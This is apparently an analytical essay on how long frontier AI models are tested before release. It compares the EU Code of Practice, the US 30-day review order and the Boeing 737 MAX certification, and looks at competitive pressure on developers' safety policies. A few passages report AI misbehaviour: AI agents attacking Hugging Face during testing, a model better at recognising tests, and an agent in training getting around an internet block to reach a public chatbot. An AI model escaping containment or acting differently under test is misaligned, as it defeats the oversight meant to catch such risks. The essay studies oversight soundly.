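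Incidents need prompt reporting, and a dangerous new capability needs a decision before release. Questions about a company's monitoring, security and training practices can usually wait for a scheduled review, because those practices apply to many models. Before each launch, a developer could therefore briefly tell reviewers which conclusions in its last report the new model might invalidate. Anthropic's extra analyses partly serve this purpose, but the company decides when they are necessary, and no outsider has to check them before release.

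### Other developers

When Anthropic published its pilot in October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete case of this kind from another frontier developer. The nearest equivalent since then is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the pilot round of its periodic company assessments. It covers misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it redacted no information from the companies that was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

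METR wrote this assessment itself, so it is an outside investigation rather than a review of the companies' own safety cases. With this approach, METR can compare several companies over the same period, but no company has to explain why its models are safe enough and defend that explanation to a critic.

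## The European Union's 20 business days

Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must explain to a regulator why the risks from their most advanced models are acceptable. The code also suggests that testing take at least 20 business days, or four weeks. Few outside evaluators have reported having that long with a frontier model.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission released on 10 July 2025, sets out the safety rules. The Code gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign in 2025.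 Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way, and signing does not prove compliance.

### Who gets the time

The Code requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and on how new the test method is. An appendix gives the example of at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods".

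Signatories commit to providing adequate time, but the 20 business days are guidance. A developer could more easily defend a shorter period for repeating a familiar test than for running one that evaluators still had to invent, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.

The guidance covers both the developer's own evaluators and external ones. Several teams can work at once, so adding evaluators doesn't necessarily lengthen the wait. The Code does not require evaluators to spend the 20 days on the final version of the model, and it sets no minimum gap between the end of testing and the release.

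A signatory must use external evaluators unless the model is similar enough to an earlier one or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. To rely on the second exception, it must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. A signatory that ran the call and then the evaluation would need about 56 calendar days, almost exactly OpenAI's average interval between top models in 2026.

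### The sequence for one model

The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the conditions for "systemic risk", or after the developer learns that it will. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Large developers plan their training runs in advance, so they usually know that a model will pass this threshold long before it is finished.

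A new signatory must also adopt a framework, a general document on how it assesses and reduces risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. An established developer already has one and only needs to keep it up to date.

During development, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at points it has chosen in advance. Before release, it carries out a full assessment. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release, then assess the model again. The Code sets no time limit for these changes.

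The company then completes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report also contains the test results, any available reports from external evaluators and a description of the resources they had. This makes it much closer to a safety case than a system card is.

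The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company can file it up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its justification and any important changes in the wider risks from AI. The regulator can therefore receive the justification first and most of the evidence three weeks later, when the public is already using the model.

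The table applies these rules to an imaginary new signatory that releases its first model on 1 March 2027. The notification date, the start of testing and the ten-day gap after testing are assumptions.

| Step | Rule | Example date | Calendar days from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing the model will qualify | 4 January 2027 | 56 before |
| Start evaluation | No fixed date | 25 January | 35 before |
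| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever is earlier | 1 February | 28 before |
| Finish 20 business days of evaluation | Before release | 19 February | 10 before |
| Release the model and file the report | Report due by release | 1 March | 0 |
| File the full report after the longest permitted delay | 15 business days after release | 22 March | 21 after |
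| File a periodic update | Within six months of the last report | 1 September | 184 after |

The six-month update applies only to models that are still among the company's most capable. The company can also skip it if the model has not changed or if it will release a more capable one within a month. At its average pace, OpenAI would have released three newer top models by the time an update was due, which means many reports might never get one.

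Other updates depend on events. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish a new assessment and update the report before it offers the changed version. After a serious incident, or after learning that its tests were misleading, it must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". In each case, it must share the update with the AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

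### Release without approval

A company can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to accept, or even read, its Model Report. Under Britain's offshore rules, by contrast, the operator of a new platform cannot start production until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it sets and justifies in its own framework. This avoids a queue at the regulator when several companies launch in the same week. But if the AI Office finds a serious flaw in the developer's safety argument, it will probably do so after release, and the remedy will be to restrict or withdraw a product that people already rely on.

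### Models similar to an earlier one

The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The developer makes this judgement separately for each type of risk. A new model could qualify for lighter treatment on biological weapons risk, for example, but not on cyberattack risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment and had its report filed. The developer must know in detail how the reference model works, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

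The developer then has to show that:

- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially.

It must leave a margin for measurement errors and missing information, and explain the judgement in the Model Report.

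A model that qualifies does not need external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it also does not need updates every six months. The developer still has to file a Model Report but could save a lot of time, because running lightweight benchmarks is much faster than having an outside team design and carry out a new evaluation.

The rule suits cheaper models better than new flagships. A smaller model that scores below its developer's best one might qualify easily. GPT-6.2 Astra probably would not have qualified by comparison with GPT-6 Astra, because it was easier to jailbreak and better at recognising tests. Even Anthropic's pairs are complicated. Claude Fable has more safeguards than Mythos, but it is open to everyone, and the Code treats the number of users and how a company distributes a model as possible sources of risk.

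As under Anthropic's policy, a series of small increases might escape extra scrutiny, because the Code does not clearly prevent a developer from comparing each model with the one just before it. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the work it skipped, but the newer model can apparently stay on the market in the meantime.

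### Whether developers meet the norm

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, also uses the 20-day figure. As Chen quotes it, the standard describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for assessing "substantially novel systems". The Code's example is broader, covering most risks and methods whether or not the system is novel. The Code does not explain why 20 days was chosen, and one document may have taken the figure from the other, so their agreement is weak evidence that 20 days is enough.

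The AI Act's requirements for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Among the later releases on Chen's list, only GPT-5 came close to the norm of 20 business days. METR first received access four weeks before the release and spent three weeks on its evaluation. For the next five releases, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.5, the disclosed testing periods ranged from three working days to two weeks. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". The US government's CAISI had a week with Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

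These periods do not prove that OpenAI or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some evaluators were repeating tests they had already built, and others may have had more time than was published. The developers' own teams may also have had 20 days or more. But the Code requires adequate time for external evaluators too, and a developer that regularly gives them a week should have to explain why the Code's usual example of 20 days does not apply.

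Giving every model the full period would also require many more evaluators. A team working on one model at a time could complete about 12 evaluations in a year of 250 working days. Anthropic alone had at least eight launches in the five months from June to November 2026. Some of those models might count as similarly safe, but an evaluator that also tests for OpenAI and Google would need several teams.

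### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements on 2 August 2026. In the year before, the AI Office held technical discussions with developers about compliance. It still prefers to start with such discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can now demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the higher of the two applies.

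The AI Office used the first of these powers within the month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that this set went to about ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. She added that evaluating these models is getting harder and requires enough time and expertise, and that the Commission had sent guidance on external evaluation with the requests.

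Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. None of these accounts reports a fine, a restriction or a finding that a company gave its evaluators too little time. The requests could still lead to one of these, because the AI Office can compare the answers with the resources each company described in its Model Reports.

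The Commission's power to act before release is less clear. Stan reports that it can evaluate models then, but a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said it would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. If the Commission keeps to this position, its checks on whether evaluators had enough time will mostly come after release.

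The Commission is also preparing to do more testing itself. It is building secure environments for examining advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission asks experts for advice on embedded evaluations in its *Call for participants*. If evaluators worked inside a company during development, they could build and debug their tests before the final model was ready.

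### State laws in America

California and New York regulate when developers must disclose safety information, but neither sets a minimum testing period. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was amended to be similar to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

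| | EU Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for evaluation | Adequate time; at least 20 business days as an example | No minimum | No minimum |
| Release report | To the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later | Public, by release | Public, by release |
| Regulator's approval before release | No | No | No |
| First report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

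In California, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, including models they never release.

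The state reports are public, whereas signatories to the EU Code have to publish only a summary of a Model Report, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But the states do not require developers to disclose how many days their evaluators had, so the public may still not know whether a test lasted three days or four weeks.

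## The United States government's 30-day window

California and New York set no minimum time for testing a frontier model. At the federal level, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, under which AI companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them. That same month, the government delayed one public release and forced two other models off the market, before its agencies had worked out how the 30-day review would operate.

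### What the order provides

The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, deals with cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development.

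Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners are likely to include operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, since the aim is to let them strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days are a maximum, and the agencies could finish in a week. The European code's suggested minimum of 20 business days is about as long as the US maximum.

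The period also ends when partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer gave the agencies a model on 1 March and they used the full 30 days, partners could receive it on 31 March. After a two-week partner preview, the public release would come on 14 April, 44 days after the review began.

Nobody has to issue a verdict at the end of the window. The order sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and the developer does not have to submit a safety case. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or any other requirement for government permission. The NSA also designates models for review based on cyber capabilities alone, so it would not designate a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

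The window is partly meant to give defenders a head start, by letting the government use a new model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before attackers can use it. By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how fast people can fix software as well as how fast they can test a model.

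### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump abandoned that draft in May, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. The administration does not appear to have publicly explained the cut to 30 days. The order's opening section gives only a general reason, that the government refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

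The release dates suggest a more practical reason for the shorter window. The longer review would have taken longer than any gap between top model releases at OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, as would Britain's 90-day assessment of changes to an oil platform. A 30-day review fits within nearly all of those gaps.

A review that fits the release schedule may still be too short to find the risks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, lists possible gaps in the order, including a review that is too short, criteria that cover too few models, and developers that decline to take part. It also notes that the agencies must do the new work within their existing budgets.

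Still, 30 days is longer than outside testers usually get. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, found previously unknown software vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6 in one week. Thirty days should be enough to repeat prepared cyber tests and follow up on worrying results, but it would be much less adequate for a whole safety case. METR took 29 days just to review one Anthropic report on one type of risk and publish its findings.

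### GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, but began with a limited preview instead. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the government requested this. About 20 companies received access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government supported a wider launch soon afterwards, unless the additional testing raised concerns. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model publicly the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

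Little is known about what anyone examined in those 13 days. OpenAI said it would continue testing and work closely with its partners. The company had spent several weeks attacking its own safeguards before the preview, and METR published its evaluation on the day the preview began, so neither was part of the extra testing. It is unclear which agency tested the model, if any did, or what result would have delayed the launch further.

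The 13 days are also a poor guide to how long a review under the order would take, because they came after partners had the model, whereas the order gives the government access before partners. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before 26 June, but it is unclear how long officials had the models themselves. CAISI may have started earlier under a separate agreement. By May, all five major American developers had agreed to give CAISI models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

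The request delayed OpenAI's release from 64 days after GPT-5.5 to 77 days after. The company could manage the delay, but learned about it so late that its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news" on the planned launch day.

Accounts of the government's role in choosing the first users differ slightly. Axios writes that the government approved the companies, while OpenAI writes only that it told the government which companies were taking part. If officials could reject a company, they had some control over the release, even though the order creates no licensing requirement.

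### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released. The models' system card is dated 9 June. The controls barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic withdrew the models from all public use, perhaps because it could not check every user's nationality.

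This was an emergency restriction under a different legal power, and it should not count as review time. It had no planned length and no published list of questions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that Anthropic claimed to have tested the model with officials and received assurances that it was safe. The government then justified the controls with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an expert evaluation to support them. Fable was available again by 17 July, when Cato wrote about its return, so its suspension lasted five weeks at most.

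A government may need the power to act this quickly. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate. But a company cannot plan around a suspension of unknown length as it can around a 30-day review. An article in War on the Rocks warns that each unpredictable pause may push customers towards Chinese models, and argues for the kind of formal regulator that Trump's order avoids.

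### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in time for the August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was ready and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework.

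In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The unanswered questions that Conner (2026) listed that day in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* include which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

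Without the text, nobody outside the process can tell when the 30 days begin. They might start when the developer hands over the model, or only after the NSA has decided that the model is covered. In the second case, the NSA's decision time would be added to the 30 days. European railway authorities avoid this confusion by starting their four months on the day an application is complete.

### Whether it works as a licence

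Critics on the left and right argue that the system is voluntary only in name. The Cato Institute calls it "a licensing system in disguise". The Center for American Progress points out that in June the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch and waited for approval before going further.

The review's design also encourages companies to take part. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the benchmark is classified, so a developer has to ask to find out whether its model is covered. Cooperating may also bring a commercial advantage, since the government helps choose who gets early access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* adds that companies that refuse could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

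The White House's denial appears in section 3(c) of the order. The June suspension does not strictly contradict that section, which limits only what the section itself authorises and leaves existing powers, such as export controls, unchanged. A company can therefore be free to skip the review and still have reason to fear the consequences. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel, head of the trade group Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's voluntary and phased approach.

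The critics have a good case that GPT-5.6 needed permission, since OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for its approval. One launch and one suspension are weaker evidence that every covered model now needs permission. If they all do, developers have the burden of a licence without some of its usual protections. Britain's offshore regulator can stop a platform from operating, but it publishes its timetable, so the company knows when to expect a decision. Under Trump's order, a developer has no assurance that it can release its model on day 31.

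On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House that includes audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced milestones do not include a testing period before release.

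The government's own testing has become harder to follow. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### National reviews in sequence

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

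The total review time depends on whether the reviews run at the same time or one after another. Suppose the American agencies use all 30 days, AISI needs the eight days it had with Claude Opus 4.5, and another team carries out a 28-day evaluation to meet the European code. The reviews would take 30 days if they all started together and 66 days if each waited for the previous one to finish.

| Arrangement | Days until the last review ends |
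|---|---|
| All three run at once | 30 |
| AISI waits for the American review; the European evaluation runs alongside | 38 |
| Each review waits for the one before | 66 |

The last arrangement would take longer than the average of 57 days between OpenAI's top models, even though no single review lasts more than 30 days.

Waiting for the American review to finish does not always delay the public release. If a 13-day partner preview followed the 30-day review, AISI could do its eight days of testing during the preview, and the public would still get the model after 43 days. But the partners would already have the model by the time AISI reported any problems.

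Fixing flaws adds more delay when the reviews run one after the other. If AISI found a flaw after the American review and the developer retrained the model, the American agencies might have to repeat some of their tests. With parallel reviews, the developer could fix all the problems together. Sequential reviews do let the second reviewer build on the first one's work, but the American agencies would have to share the results of a classified benchmark. They also spare the developer from supporting several teams of testers at once.

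A developer with a fixed launch date may drop the later review. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It said the model was available only to some American organisations, and Mint reports that Anthropic appears to have followed the White House's request. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release two days later, so the restriction did not affect every model.

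On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American companies could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If so, the two governments can test in parallel again, provided developers give them both the model early enough.

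## Competitive pressure on review time

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Official US inquiries found that commercial pressure had affected the aircraft's design and how much the regulator learned about it. AI developers also have a reason to hurry, because a new model typically leads its rivals for only a few weeks.

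### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing first planned to respond with an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade. In 2011 it decided to put new engines on its existing 737 instead, reportedly after the head of American Airlines warned that his company was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. Boeing announced the plan in August 2011, applied for certification in January 2012 and received it in March 2017.

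The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

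The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, found schedule and cost pressure throughout the programme. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and one of their mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from testing the aircraft's electronics to save money. It later gave the chief project engineer stock options for keeping to the schedule.

The pressure also affected Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. By then the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Several FAA experts told reporters that their own managers had pressed them to work faster while the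 MAX was nine months behind the A320neo. Their account appears in *Delegated to Boeing*, a press report reposted on a pilots' forum, so it is weaker evidence than the official inquiries.

The FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and this seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of time, since it still had five years to certify the aircraft. In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

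The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the MCAS software until after the first crash. An earlier report by the same office found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on changes to the software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

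Competition gave Boeing a reason to keep the old design and make the changes look small. A regulator that reviews AI upgrades more lightly than new models would give developers the same incentive. The European code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" has this weakness because the developer decides whether its model qualifies.

### Other causes of the crashes

Schedule pressure does not explain everything that went wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots could handle an MCAS failure, even though one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to one in a simulator in 2012. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the simulator result with the FAA or the airlines.

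There were also maintenance problems. The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic fitted the refurbished sensor that gave the false readings. The crew on the next flight regained control by switching off power to the tail control, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next day's pilots lacked information that might have saved them.

The House committee attributed the crashes to technical errors, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight by the FAA. A company with no serious rival could have made the same mistakes. More time would not have fixed the certification guidance. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that its guidance did not properly cover new technology in old aircraft designs.

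### The second review and the reforms

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and allowed it to fly again on 18 November 2020, 616 days later. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists the steps in between. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers, and the FAA tested how it behaved in failures. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, the FAA audited the software twice, and the public commented on the design changes and the new pilot training. Boeing submitted its final design documents on 16 October 2020, and the FAA was able to approve the design only 32 days later because so much testing had already happened.

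Boeing had trailed Airbus by nine months, and the grounding of the 737 MAX lasted more than twice that long. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, even during the second review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can control an aircraft without a pilot's command, and gives the FAA more say over which of the manufacturers' employees can act on its behalf. These rules address missing information and conflicts of interest, but do not set a minimum time for certification.

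In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the certificates that each new MAX needs before it can fly. It returned part of this power on 29 September 2025, and Boeing and the FAA now issue certificates in alternating weeks, according to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*. The inspector general's website still lists two of the office's 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule for changed aircraft to deal properly with new technology.

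### What a four-week wait costs an AI developer

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year. From February 2024 to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

If a developer waits four weeks for an outside review while its rivals release on schedule, its model loses four weeks of the time it would have been ranked first.

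| Time the model would have led | Time left after a four-week wait | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks, about as long as OpenAI's o1 | 9 weeks | 31% |
| 7 weeks, the median | 3 weeks | 57% |
| 4 weeks or less | None | 100% |

If every developer has to wait four weeks, the next rival's model also arrives four weeks later, so each model stays in front for just as long and customers cannot switch to a competitor's newer model during the review. The wait still delays developers' revenue from each improvement, and companies that are behind take longer to catch up. A common wait does not necessarily reduce the number of releases. If developers keep training the next model during each review, they can release just as often, with each model arriving four weeks later.

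The seven-week figure understates how long a company typically holds the lead, since some models lost the lead to another model from the same developer. OpenAI's o1, for example, replaced OpenAI's o1-mini. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies. Over the same 28 months, that would be one change about every ten weeks, so a four-week wait would use up about 40% of the time a typical company holds the lead.

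The lead can also be too small to measure reliably. Epoch gave o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead with 144.6, but its interval started at 142.6. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a developer that waited four weeks would fall about one point further behind the trend, which is less than the uncertainty in many of the scores. Customers might hardly notice, though the developer would still lose the publicity of being first.

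Boeing had more to lose from a single delay than an AI developer does, because an airline that buys a rival's aircraft may keep them for decades, while many AI customers can switch back when the next model comes out. But several times a year, an AI developer has to decide whether to delay a release.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies account for competition. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025, OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities and decides what safeguards they require. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

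OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It must:

- confirm that the risk landscape has really changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The rationale for the clause is that withholding a model may prevent little harm if its dangerous capabilities are already available elsewhere. But a second model can still add risk, because it may reach more people or have weaknesses that the first one lacks. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

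Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It described this situation as likely enough to prepare for, although it had not yet happened.

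In two cases, Anthropic's new policy commits it to delaying a model capable enough to greatly speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will delay its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

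Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case Anthropic warned about. The first may also end early, because the policy does not specify how long a lead must be to count as significant, and a four-week review would use up more than half of an expected seven-week lead.

The second commitment could help all the companies slow down, because each can wait if it knows the others will. But they must be able to check each other's safety measures, which is difficult when they publish little about how long outsiders had to test a model. Anthropic would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

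Critics objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. A commenter on the post's copy on the LessWrong forum wrote that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding. The Anthropic policy that took effect in July 2026 still has an appendix on competitors.

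### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

Competitive pressure does not always stop a developer from holding back a model. OpenAI held back its own models more than once in August and September 2026 while its rivals were releasing theirs.

On 7 August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

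OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after placing it at the Critical level. Despite the pauses, the model came out 56 days after OpenAI's previous flagship, one day less than the company's average gap for the year, so customers would not have seen an unusual delay.

The next interruption began on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. After reporting the incident on 25 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the pause was to last until OpenAI was confident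 in its additional safeguards.

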